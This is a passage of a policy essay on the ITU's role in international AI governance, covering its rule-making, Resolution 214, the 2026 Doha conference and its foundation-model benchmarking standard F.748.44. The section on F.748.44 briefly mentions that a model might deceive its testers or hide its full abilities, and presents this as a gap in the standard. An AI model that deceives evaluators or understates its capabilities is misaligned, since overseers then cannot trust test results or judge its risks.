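# The International Telecommunication Union as a central venue for international AI governance

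## How the ITU makes rules, and how far its model fits AI

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Twenty European states founded it in Paris in 1865 to make their telegraph networks work together, eighty years before the UN existed. It now has 194 member states and is based in Geneva. Its members agree on the uses of the radio spectrum, prevent interference between satellite signals and write technical standards for networks. The ITU also helps poorer countries build networks and runs AI for Good, a summit on the uses of artificial intelligence.

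One idea is to make the ITU the main venue for AI governance. Another is to leave the ITU to telecommunications and set up a new AI organization modeled on it, with universal membership, technical committees, a few binding rules and many voluntary ones.

Some have openly supported making the ITU the venue. After an ITU meeting in 2024, CircleID's *The UN's AI Leadership* (2024) announced that the ITU had taken on the worldwide coordination of AI safety, treating the attendance of the powerful and the absence of objections as sufficient. Attendance does not confer that role, because member states set the ITU's remit on AI by resolution, chiefly Resolution 214 of 2022. The commentator thought the role suited the UN but warned that coordination tends to turn into regulation. The Carnegie Council (2023), an ethics institute in New York, suggested a smaller role, in which the ITU would work with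 UNESCO and the UN's human rights office on a compliance body with limited enforcement powers. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, lists adapting existing bodies such as the ITU as a distinct school of thought.

Few people have explicitly proposed copying the ITU for AI, and politicians and executives have mostly favoured other models. According to *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, wanted an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted one of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the precedents that scholars use, including the civil aviation agency, the UN's climate science panel, financial standard-setters and arms control treaties, but not the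 ITU. Perhaps the closest proposal to an ITU for AI comes from Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, who argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) for a treaty-based World AI Cooperation Organization, following a Chinese initiative of 2025. Huang would model its expert committees on those of the ITU and the aviation agency, and its binding powers on the IAEA's, because technical bodies "can recommend but cannot compel".

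### Members, sectors and votes

The ITU works through three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector manages spectrum and satellite orbits, the Standardization Sector (ITU-T) writes technical standards for networks, and the Development Sector assists developing countries. The Plenipotentiary Conference is above all three. Member states meet there every four years to set policy and financial limits and to elect the Secretary-General. A Council of 48 states governs between conferences.

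Under Article 3 of the ITU Constitution, each member state has one vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference and in the study groups that develop standards. About 900 companies, universities and other organizations also belong to the ITU. Those with Sector Member status may chair meetings and take part in adopting standards, but they do not vote, as *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) notes in examining what rival settlements there could learn from the ITU. Members mostly work by consensus and vote only when needed.

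### Three kinds of rule, and what happens to a state that ignores them

The Radio Regulations are a treaty on the use of frequencies and satellite orbits, which governments revise at world conferences every three to four years. Member states must follow them and impose them on the operators they license, with an exemption mainly for military radio. The ITU has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. If a state ignores the Regulations, its stations have no claim to protection from interference, and other governments can demand that they stop interfering. These consequences are sometimes a weak deterrent. Iran asked the ITU to stop SpaceX's Starlink satellites from serving its territory, and the ITU found in Iran's favour in October 2023 and again in March 2024, but it had no penalty to impose either time.

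The International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on services such as international calls and how operators pay each other for them, are formally just as binding. But a state that dislikes a new version can decline to sign it and stay under the old one, as dozens did when members split over the 2012 revision. A state that breaks a version it has accepted faces complaints from other governments and, at most, arbitration.

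The ITU-T's technical standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a state writes them into its own law. Many states do, and Huang attributes the Recommendations' real authority to this practice. There is also commercial pressure to follow them, since equipment that departs from a common standard may not connect to anyone else's. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards organization outside the UN, as saying that international standards give those who follow them credibility and access to markets.

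### A satellite filing, step by step

Any argument that the ITU is a model for AI governance rests mostly on the Radio Regulations. Suppose, for example, that a Ghanaian company wants to put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite stays over the same spot on the ground. Ghana's government has to apply to the ITU for it, because the company cannot apply directly. The ITU's guide to the procedure, which reflects the rules as of 2015, sets out the stages.

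1. **Filing.** Ghana's regulator picks frequencies from a band that the Regulations allocate to this kind of service. It sends the technical details of the satellite to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's permanent office for spectrum, up to seven years before the planned start of service. The date on which the Bureau receives the complete filing fixes Ghana's place in the queue.
2. **Publication.** The Bureau checks the filing against the Regulations and works out whose networks the satellite might disturb. For two geostationary satellites the test may be how close they sit along the orbit, how strong the new signal is, or how much noise it would add to the other network's receivers. The Bureau then publishes the details, with the governments that Ghana must deal with.
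3. **Coordination.** Ghana negotiates with each of them. If France filed earlier for a nearby position, Ghana may have to lower its power, reshape a beam or shift frequency. France must take part in good faith, because coordination is a formal duty on both sides, and the Bureau will help if asked.
4. **Recording.** Ghana notifies the Bureau of the final frequencies. The Bureau examines them once more and enters them in the Master International Frequency Register, which SATRC (2025), the council of South Asian telecom regulators, describes as the definitive record of assignments that conform to the Regulations.

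Because of the entry, other governments must take Ghana's satellite into account when they assign their own frequencies. Any government that files later must coordinate with Ghana, as Ghana did with France.

"First come, first served" favours countries that already have a space industry, so as the geostationary orbit filled up, member states set aside part of the spectrum under fixed plans that give every country an orbital position to use whenever it is ready. The rule also encourages claims to capacity that nobody needs yet, and after a review that began in 1994, governments added "due diligence" requirements for some satellite services.

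Ghana has selfish reasons to go through this process. Two strong signals on one frequency in the same patch of sky disrupt each other, so a state that skips the process damages its own service as well as its neighbour's. It also loses its standing to complain. The affected state notices quickly, so the ITU doesn't have to do much of the policing itself. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra base their whole argument on this kind of motive. They assume no goodwill among the settlers of Mars, only that each would lose far more by refusing to cooperate than by agreeing on common protocols. On Earth, as they concede, the lack of a common technical standard usually causes only inefficiency, but spectrum is one of the areas where it can cause failure.

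### What an AI register would hold

An AI register based on the ITU's frequency register would need something to record. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions proposals for developers to report their training runs, the long computations that produce a model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests exploring an ownership register for specialized AI chips, each with its own hardware ID. The Carnegie Council proposal includes a global repository for the provenance of data, code and models.

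Of AI's inputs, chips are the most like spectrum. Trager and colleagues call computing power "rivalrous", meaning that if one owner has it, another can't, and they think it may be the easiest input to control internationally. But Ghana needs the frequency register because someone else's signal could interfere with its satellite's. A company with ten thousand chips can use them fully whether or not a register lists them, even if a rival is training a similar model at the same time. Registering chips would therefore give other governments useful information but wouldn't protect the state that registered them.

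Compliance would also be harder to check for AI than for radio, because a developer that breaks the rules doesn't cause interference that neighbouring countries can detect. Some tests of a model require access to its inner workings, and governments with leading AI companies worry that inspectors would take secrets home, as some believe happened at the IAEA. Large data centres are hard to hide, which Ho and colleagues suggest could help track the biggest training runs. But they also cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A register of large runs would therefore miss more and more of the important models unless its administrators kept lowering the size threshold.

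The ITU's orbital plans, which reserve a place for every country, have a more promising counterpart in AI. Participants at a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Leaving an orbital position empty costs other states little, but somebody would have to buy the processors and power them.

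A binding treaty on AI services, equivalent to the International Telecommunication Regulations, is unlikely. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told a panel at the AI for Good summit in July 2026 that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the current political climate. According to Stokel-Walker, he said the remaining options are "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that apply wherever a product is used. Events since then support his view. In September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, but such a framework need not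 be a treaty.

Voluntary Recommendations would be the easiest instrument to copy, but whether they would work depends on their subject. Manufacturers mostly follow telephone standards without being forced to, because a telephone that ignores them cannot reach anyone. AI developers could have the same incentive to follow standards for how AI systems identify themselves and exchange messages. Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE complained at the July summit that this connecting layer does not yet exist. Developers have no such incentive to follow a safety standard, because a model that fails a safety test runs just as well as one that passes and may reach the market sooner.

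### Market access in place of interference

The main objection to a telecom-style regime for AI is that AI has no counterpart to mutual interference. Spectrum is close to a coordination game, because each state does best by keeping to the plan when the others do. Advanced AI looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state may gain most by pressing ahead while the others hold back. Ho and colleagues expect the geopolitical rewards of AI to make states reluctant to regulate it adequately.

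The objection can be overstated. A careless developer may harm its own country first, and a government that feared such an accident would have its own reasons to want rules. But governments do not all fear this equally. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* surveys writers who contrast the present disagreement about AI risks with the unified response to Hiroshima.

Trager and colleagues propose using trade to create an incentive where no natural incentive exists. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. National regulators would license and supervise domestic developers, while the organization would set minimum standards and examine whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell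 those jurisdictions advanced chips. To discourage states from leaving enforcement to others, certification would also require each state to write these trade restrictions into its own law. States would then need to act together to avoid enforcement rather than to carry it out.

This scheme is modeled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, and two UN agencies, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for shipping and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for air travel. The ITU is not among the models, and comparing it with these three bodies suggests why.

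| Regime | What the body examines | What a state risks by falling short |
|---|---|---|
| ITU (radio) | Individual frequency assignments | Its claim to protection from interference |
| ICAO (aviation) | The state's oversight of its aviation industry | Other countries may ban its airlines |
| IMO (shipping) | The state's compliance with shipping standards | Foreign ports may detain its ships or turn them away |
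| FATF (money laundering) | The state's laws and how well it enforces them | A place on a public "black" or "grey" list |
| Proposed International AI Organization | The state's AI laws and its capacity to enforce them | Markets for its AI products, and supplies of chips |

Aviation shows that the mechanism can work. ICAO audits each state's safety oversight and publishes the results, but it does not ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration bars the airlines of countries that fall short, and China accepts foreign crew licences only where the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties in which those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their purpose. The scheme relies on national import rules rather than a treaty that gives powers to a world body, which is roughly the option Lamanauskas thinks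 is still available.

The proposal by Trager and colleagues still has two weak points. First, authorities can see an airliner land, but a model can cross a border as a download, and a customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a machine part. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. The second and bigger problem is participation. ICAO's standards are effective because the United States and other large markets enforce them. If the United States rejects the AI regime, the remaining members have to shut out American AI or make an exception for the country that matters most. Trager and colleagues would let a small group of states begin and add others later. That is a sensible way to start, but it does not settle how the group should treat American products in the meantime.

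### Where standard-setting fits in designs for an AI institution

Ho and colleagues divide the possible tasks of international AI governance among four institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, a governance organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. They class the ITU's existing AI work as consensus-building because of AI for Good, alongside efforts by the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For early work on AI safety standards, they cite the IEC and its sister body, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They cite the ITU's telecom work, along with FATF and ICAO, as an example of how a governance organization could set standards and help states apply them. Their examples for monitoring are FATF, ICAO and the IMO, but not the ITU.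 This omission seems right, because the ITU is a poor model for checking whether states obey rules, though a fair one for writing them.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, also put standards first, because they thought states did not yet understand AI or agree on it well enough for binding law. They wanted a new organization to start informally, with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards, which the ITU-T already produces. It would become more formal if agreement grew, as the loose post-war trade agreement GATT eventually became the World Trade Organization. They suggest several existing bodies that could take on the job, including groups at the OECD and UNESCO, the Global Partnership on AI and a roundtable in Dubai, but not the ITU. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a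 study of China's proposed organization, classes the ITU among functional or technical agencies rather than general makers of AI rules.

The United Nations University working paper *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) rejects "copy-pasting" any existing institution. Because the UN has little capacity for technical oversight of the most advanced models, the paper recommends that a UN body concentrate on norms and consensus instead of technical regulation. On that view, the ITU's AI for Good is closer to the right role for the UN than the Radio Regulations are.

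An AI body modelled on the ITU would also have to decide whether to give each state one vote, as the ITU does. Huang wants equal votes for all states, to give developing countries leverage over the few that lead in AI. Trager and colleagues expect powerful states to stay away from a body in which they have no extra influence, and they list ways to provide it, such as votes weighted by economic size or permanent seats on the board. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A large state that loses an ITU vote on spectrum has a strong reason to stay, because it still needs other countries not to interfere with its satellites' signals. A leading AI state that lost a vote on safety rules could leave and keep its models and chips, and it would also keep its customers unless other countries closed their markets.

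## Who decides what the ITU may do about AI

In December 2012, ITU members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, then 24 years old. Russia, China and a number of Arab and African governments wanted the treaty to cover some internet matters, while the United States and most of Europe wanted to keep the internet out of it. A group of powerful states, including the United States, lost the vote and refused to sign the revised treaty.

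The ITU's leaders had promised that the conference would work by consensus, but near the end Iran asked for a vote on a sentence in the preamble about states' right of access to international telecommunication services. It passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. The revised treaty also had new articles on network security and spam, which opponents thought governments could use to justify censorship. Delegates attached a non-binding resolution that encouraged the ITU to take a more active part in internet matters. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 signed in Dubai, including China, Russia, Brazil and most African and Arab states. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, India and nearly all of Europe.

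Western governments have been wary of any wider mandate for the ITU since the 2012 conference in Dubai. They learned there that the ITU decides by consensus only out of habit, and that a member with majority support can call a vote instead. They also saw how much trouble a few loosely worded sentences could cause. In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the Internet Society, a non-profit that defends the internet's open technical standards, still gives the "divisive 2012 split outcome" as a reason not to hold another such conference.

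### From proposal to task

Article 1 of the ITU Constitution states the organization's purposes, and the Plenipotentiary Conference can amend it. In practice, members change the ITU's direction through resolutions, which are easier to revise. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) gave this as the reason for asking the Doha conference not to amend the Constitution.

A resolution begins as a proposal from one or more governments or from a regional organization. Most proposals come from the regional organizations, according to the Internet Society. Europe's is the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT), which includes many countries outside the EU, such as Iceland and Ukraine. Companies and civil society groups attend the ITU conference only as observers.

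If several groups submit texts on one subject, delegates combine them into a single draft, which the full conference normally adopts without a vote. The Secretary-General then carries out the resolution and reports on it to the Council, every year in the case of AI. Members can amend the text four years later. Because members want agreement, a large bloc can usually keep out a new clause it dislikes, but a bloc that wants to remove an old clause may find it hard to do so.

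### Who wrote Resolution 214

The ITU had no Plenipotentiary resolution on AI before 2022, though its study groups were already looking at AI in telecom networks and it had run AI for Good since 2017. Western governments proposed the first resolution. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecom consultant, writes in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* that the adopted text combined a proposal from the United States and Canada with one from Europe.

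The only reason Canada and the United States gave for their draft was to start a discussion. But the ITU was working on AI anyway, and until members passed a resolution, nothing dealt specifically with how far that work could go. By writing the first draft, the governments most worried about a wide mandate could set its limits themselves, which may explain why they proposed a resolution even after Dubai.

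The European draft, CEPT's *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), was the more cautious of the two. Its main clause would have had the ITU help governments find existing information and advice. It also stated that many of the ethical and social questions AI raises fall outside the ITU's remit. The table compares the other draft, Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), with Resolution 214 itself, listed in the conference's records as the ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022).

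| Subject | US and Canadian draft | Resolution 214 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the mandate | A separate clause: AI work stays within the mandate and core competencies "related to telecommunications/ICTs" | Opening words that govern both main clauses: "within its mandate and core competencies" |
| Study of AI | Examine how AI can make telecommunications more efficient | Continue work on AI "related to" telecommunications, including studies, information-sharing and training on efficiency |
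| Support for AI | Widen access to telecommunications and bridge digital divides, so that AI can develop | Foster a telecommunication "ecosystem" in which others can deploy AI |
| Focus of the Secretary-General's efforts | Networks that support AI, and AI that improves networks | The same, almost word for word |
| Work with other UN agencies | Realize the benefits of AI for sustainable development, for example through AI for Good | The same, with the ITU's repository of AI projects added |
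| Developing countries | No separate instruction | Share information and advice on using AI in telecommunications |
| Coordination with outside bodies | No separate instruction | Identify opportunities for it, "as appropriate" |
| Risks | No mention | Two mentions of "opportunities and challenges" |
| Reports | Every year to the Council | Every year to the Council, and to the next Plenipotentiary |

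Resolution 214 keeps most of the North American draft, and most of the additions are mild. The first main clause became broader, though, because work "related to" telecommunications, "including" studies of efficiency, can cover more than efficiency. Delegates also dropped the European statement about ethical and social issues. As a result, the resolution neither directs the ITU to work on AI ethics or regulation nor forbids it from doing so.

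The resolution's broadest instruction concerns work with other UN agencies. It covers AI for sustainable development in general, so a project on crop disease or medical scans could qualify even if it had little to do with networks. Canada and the United States wrote this clause, so AI for Good's place in the mandate was partly an American idea.

### More resolutions, and a proposed working group

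Some members soon wanted a more permanent forum, and in June 2024 several governments submitted the *Proposal to establish a Working Group on Artificial Intelligence under Council*. The ITU's public entry describes it only as a "multi-country contribution" and doesn't name the sponsors or give the Council's decision. The Council already has a working group on internet policy, open only to governments. The Internet Society opposes giving that group any larger role because internet decisions could then move to a body that excludes engineers and companies. An AI group open only to governments would have raised the same objection. In 2026 the Secretary-General's annual report on AI still went to the Council as a whole.

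Resolutions for individual sectors were less contentious. Before the ITU-T's assembly in New Delhi in October 2024, three Western governments again submitted a draft. Australia, Canada and the United States proposed *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024), which listed a US State Department official as the contact. They wanted study groups to keep writing Recommendations on applying AI to telecommunications, including running and securing networks, and to update them as the technology changed. The director of the ITU-T's permanent office would also help developing countries apply the standards. As in 2022, the three governments limited the work to existing mandates and core competencies. The assembly adopted Resolution 101, on AI.

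The Development Sector followed at its conference in Baku in November 2025, where delegates came from 160 member states, according to the Caribbean Telecommunications Union's (CTU) *WTDC 25 Provisional Final Report* (2025). Egypt proposed an AI resolution, and the conference adopted it as Resolution 91, which CTU's *WTDC Alignment for the Americas* (2025) lists under the title "Artificial intelligence technologies in telecommunication development". Here the initiative for the resolution came from a developing country, but its title still ties AI to telecommunications.

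Within about three years, the ITU went from having no Plenipotentiary resolution on AI to having one for the whole organization and one each for two of its three sectors. Its staff were also describing the work more broadly. The Secretary-General's 2026 *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* to the Council sorts AI activities under three headings, one of them "Standards and Policy", although Resolution 214 contains no instruction to work on AI policy. The report also mentions a request for extra money. It invited the Council to "note" these activities, which is a fairly light form of supervision.

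### The American proposal for Doha

By then the United States had turned against this kind of growth. At the end of 2025, its *Proposed updates to the ITU Strategic Plan* (2025) suggested edits to the ITU's draft plan for 2028 to 2031, including a line about "preventing expansion of the core mission". In February 2026 Arielle Roth, head of the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, said Washington would fight any move to make the ITU an internet regulator. She also supported a second term for the ITU's American Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, according to Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026). The administration evidently wanted to keep the ITU's leader but narrow the organization's role.

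The US proposal on Resolution 214 went online on 25 October, two weeks before the conference opened. Rutkowski, who regards the resolution's 2022 text as a global consensus, found the proposal among 287 contributions from member states. According to his account in CircleID, it would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

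The new term, "super intelligence", is the strangest of these. It usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, while telecom operators use much more ordinary systems to predict traffic or find faults. Members wrote the resolution to cover those systems, and it would no longer do so if the ITU took the term literally. If the term was only a new name for all AI, the change would have little practical effect, and states would have had to agree on a definition for no clear gain.

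The prohibition, which named governance, regulation and ethics, mattered more because it would have removed the ITU's argument for hosting discussions of AI governance. Under the 2022 text, the ITU can argue that bringing people together is one of its core competencies, and AI for Good has included sessions on governance since 2024. The ban would also have gone well beyond CEPT's 2022 wording, which left "many" of AI's social and ethical issues to other bodies but didn't forbid the ITU to address any of them.

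### Five other texts, and the EU's position

Five other proposals on Resolution 214 came from the African Telecommunications Union, CEPT, Australia, the Arab states and, jointly, China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls them all modest. The 2012 division between states that signed in Dubai and those that did not is a poor guide to which states will work together on AI. Australia, which had drafted the 2024 text with the United States and Canada, this time submitted its own proposal. India, which had not signed in Dubai, submitted a joint proposal with China, which had signed.

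EU ministers had settled their position in June in the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026). They wanted the ITU to stay within its mandate and avoid duplicating other organizations' work, and they opposed both a new conference on the International Telecommunication Regulations and any substantial revision of that treaty. Their views on all of these points were close to those of the US government.

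They differed on AI. The ministers supported the ITU's work with other UN agencies on "trustworthy and human-centric" AI for development, and gave AI for Good as the example. They also said they would try to keep ITU outcomes consistent with "relevant regulatory and governance frameworks", and mentioned the EU's AI Act. Because the EU already has this law, it gains if the ITU's work fits it and loses if other governments use the ITU to promote something incompatible. The American ban would have prevented those governments from doing so, but it would also have prevented ITU work that fits the EU's law.

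The Internet Society took a middle position, supporting ITU studies of AI as long as they stayed within the ITU's technical remit and did not duplicate work under way elsewhere. It has an interest in this position because it belongs to the network of non-governmental bodies that would lose influence to a stronger ITU. But its worry about duplication is reasonable, since Resolution 214 lists UNESCO, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, and ISO and IEC among those already working on AI principles or standards.

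### What governments agreed in Doha

The conference ended on 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* (2026) reports that 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the package of decisions and resolutions. Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* reports that she won 164 of 173 votes. She evidently had the support of governments that disagreed with each other about the ITU's remit.

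The final wording of Resolution 214 is not public. The ITU posted provisional Final Acts on the closing day but restricts them to authorized users, so for now the available evidence is the ITU's closing announcement and news reports. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists the members' agreed priorities for AI, which are to promote its "secure and interoperable use", support international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" ICTs, and help developing countries build skills.

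This is somewhat broader than the 2022 resolution, which covered studies, information-sharing and training but did not instruct the ITU to support AI standards. The standards are still supposed to serve ICTs, and the 2024 assembly had already told the ITU-T to work on AI. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to "expand" the ITU's work on AI. That is fair if it means more activity, but nothing in the announced priorities gives the ITU authority over AI companies or governments' AI laws.

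The list refers to "AI" and never to "super intelligence", which suggests that the United States failed to change the term. The announced priorities also leave out AI governance, regulation and ethics. This could be because the United States won its proposed ban or because members kept to the subjects of 2022.

The future of the International Telecommunication Regulations is just as unclear. Some governments had asked the Doha conference to reopen the treaty, and others had asked it to end the regular reviews. CircleID points out that the closing announcement does not explain how governments resolved this.

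### Whether coordination can grow into regulation

There is some precedent for the fear that the ITU's coordinating role on AI will turn into regulation. The Internet Society notes that the ITU has expanded from telecommunications into information technology and internet studies since its 1998 Plenipotentiary, and that members still disagree about how far it should go. The ITU's work on AI has grown in a similar way, through new resolutions at successive conferences. The usual reply is that members work by consensus and that every AI text confines the ITU to its mandate.

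That clause is weaker than it looks because it requires the ITU to stay within its mandate without defining where the mandate ends, which is what members disagree about. "Telecommunications" is a fairly clear limit, but "ICTs" could describe almost any computer system, including a chatbot. Between conferences, the ITU's own staff are the first to decide whether a project fits the mandate, and the Council sees a report once a year. The United States apparently did not trust the clause, since there would have been little need for a ban in 2026 if it already kept the ITU away from AI regulation.

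Consensus is a better safeguard against new powers, but the vote in Dubai showed that a majority can set it aside. The United States and its allies then refused to sign the revised treaty, and it did not bind them. A majority at the ITU could probably pass an ambitious resolution on AI over American objections. It could not make the United States obey, because Plenipotentiary resolutions direct the ITU's work and do not regulate companies, and new binding rules on AI would need a treaty that each state could reject.

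Consensus does much less to stop ordinary work from gradually expanding. No government has much reason to block a training course or a study, and each new activity makes the next seem normal. Once some governments support a programme, the need for consensus also makes it hard to restrict. In Doha the United States had to persuade a conference of 179 states to forbid work that many of them wanted, whereas in 2022 it could probably have refused to accept any resolution without a narrower text.

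The ITU's growing work on AI is most likely to lead to regulation through national law. For example, the ITU might publish a voluntary standard for AI systems in mobile networks, and a government with no AI specialists might write it into its licensing rules. Companies selling there would then have to comply, though no ITU member had voted to regulate AI. Critics of the ITU would object that it had regulated AI indirectly. The government might welcome a rule that it could not have written itself, and it could repeal the rule at any time.

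## How the ITU writes AI standards, and who writes them

Most people who draft ITU standards work for telecom companies, ministries and research institutes, and most of those who draft its multimedia and AI standards are Chinese. Recommendation F.748.44, which ITU members approved in March 2025, is an example of their work. It describes how to benchmark foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other AI products.

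### From proposal to Recommendation

Work on a new subject may start in a focus group, which explores it before anyone drafts a standard. A focus group is open to people from outside the ITU's membership and often runs for a year or two. It writes reports but cannot adopt Recommendations. Two new focus groups appeared at the AI for Good summit in July 2026, one on "embodied" AI such as robots and one on verifying the identity of AI agents. Stokel-Walker reports that backers of the agent group include Huawei, China Mobile, Thales and the French and Korean governments. Many standards are developed without a focus group, and F.748.44 seems to be one of them.

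The formal process starts with a contribution, a written proposal from a member state, a company or another ITU member. If the study group accepts the subject, it appoints editors to write the text. A rapporteur leads the discussion, much of which takes place online between the group's meetings. F.748.44 entered the work programme on 19 June 2024 and passed to Study Group 21, which took over multimedia standards from two older groups in 2025.

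The proposal for this standard was probably Chinese, though it is not clear from public records who made it. The work programme entry, ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), names four editors, Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu, but lists no supporting members, and the ITU restricts access to the draft. Wang works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, and is the contact for the study group's discussions on AI. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) list him as a contributor to a Chinese report on AI standards, along with a Liu Qing from China Telecom, who may be the editor of that name. The origin of a sister standard on AI agents, ITU's *F.TE-AIA* (2024), is clearer, because China Telecom, China's industry ministry and an institute in Nanjing submitted it for approval.

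Members can approve a text by two routes. On the fast route, the study group gives its "consent" and the ITU posts the text for a four-week last call, during which both companies and governments can comment. If no member sends a substantive comment, the text becomes a Recommendation. According to the ITU's approval record, F.748.44 got consent on 24 January 2025 and approval on 16 March, about nine months after registration.

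The slow route is for texts that may affect policy or regulation. The ITU consults all member states for at least three months, and the study group then decides at its next meeting, where one government can block the text by opposing it. At its January 2025 meeting, Study Group 21 sent 43 texts down the fast route and two, both on generative AI, down the slow one (ITU, 2025). It is odd that delegates treated those two as sensitive but a benchmark for foundation models as routine, because regulators can use a benchmark too.

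After approval, regulators and buyers decide for themselves whether to adopt the text, and they have no deadline.

### What F.748.44 tests

F.748.44 is a framework for building tests. Its table of contents lists six qualities to examine: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. According to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, the standard also sets requirements for the test questions, which include multiple-choice and subjective questions at different levels of difficulty. Software or people can mark the answers.

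As a framework, F.748.44 can only partly deliver the consistent comparisons promised in the ITU summary to help users choose a product. For example, two laboratories testing the same models for a government that wants a tax helpline chatbot could both follow F.748.44 but write different questions and rank the models differently.

A shared testing system could solve this problem, and CAICT is leading an effort to build one. Stokel-Walker reports that its backers describe it as global public infrastructure for AI evaluation. They launched an international initiative to develop it at the July 2026 summit. The work appears to be at an early stage. A workshop there on evaluating foundation models had global benchmarking on its agenda, but the notice in Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026) called the workshop an "open, exploratory discussion". Whoever runs the system will choose the questions,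 languages and graders, and those choices will probably affect the results more than the wording of F.748.44.

The standard has no clause on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. It also has no clause on resistance to misuse or on whether a model might deceive its testers. Reliability and robustness matter for everyday safety, since a tax helpline should not give wrong answers when a user misspells a word. But a model could do well on all six qualities and still be dangerous, and strong reasoning and knowledge could make it more so.

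A companion standard, F.748.77, which members approved in December 2025, adds security to the qualities that testers should assess, as CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* notes. But much of the work on testing the safety of advanced models is happening outside the ITU. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part, but China did not. The same network of government testers is working on how to draw out a model's full abilities, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. Otherwise, a test may underestimate what a model can do.

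### What the figure of 470 covers

In November 2025, ITU (2025) reported more than 470 AI standards published or in development. By March 2026, the ITU's report to its Council used the same figure for "AI standards and related publications". The figure therefore includes unfinished drafts and may include technical reports.

The report gives no totals by subject, but it describes each study group's work. Four mainly apply AI to telecom networks, for example to maintain equipment, route signals or predict call quality. Others cover AI's environmental impact, the security of AI agents and the use of AI in cities. Study Group 21 is the largest contributor with a known total. The ITU says the group had published more than 150 AI-related Recommendations by November 2025, on subjects including video surveillance, the metaverse and intelligent vehicles.

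Study Group 21 also does most of the work on AI in general. Judging by their titles, about 21 of the 45 texts that it moved towards approval in January 2025 are clearly about AI. Ten of those, including F.748.44, deal with models, agents, generative AI or the platforms used to build them. The rest have narrower uses, such as detecting what a driver is doing, compressing images or finding surface defects in factory products.

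If about half of the group's 150 published AI standards are general, they number around 75, or one in six of the ITU's 470. This estimate is rough, because one meeting is a small sample and other study groups also do some general work on AI agents. But most of the 470 probably concern networks, video and devices, as one would expect from the ITU's mandate.

### China's share of the work

The most detailed figures on who does this work are in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *情報通信分野のデジュール標準に関する動向調査* (2026), a survey of official telecom standards. They cover all ITU-T work in 2025, not only AI. The last row shows Study Group 21 separately.

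| | China | South Korea | United States | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 1,891 (47%) | 525 (13%) | 186 (5%) | 4,033 |
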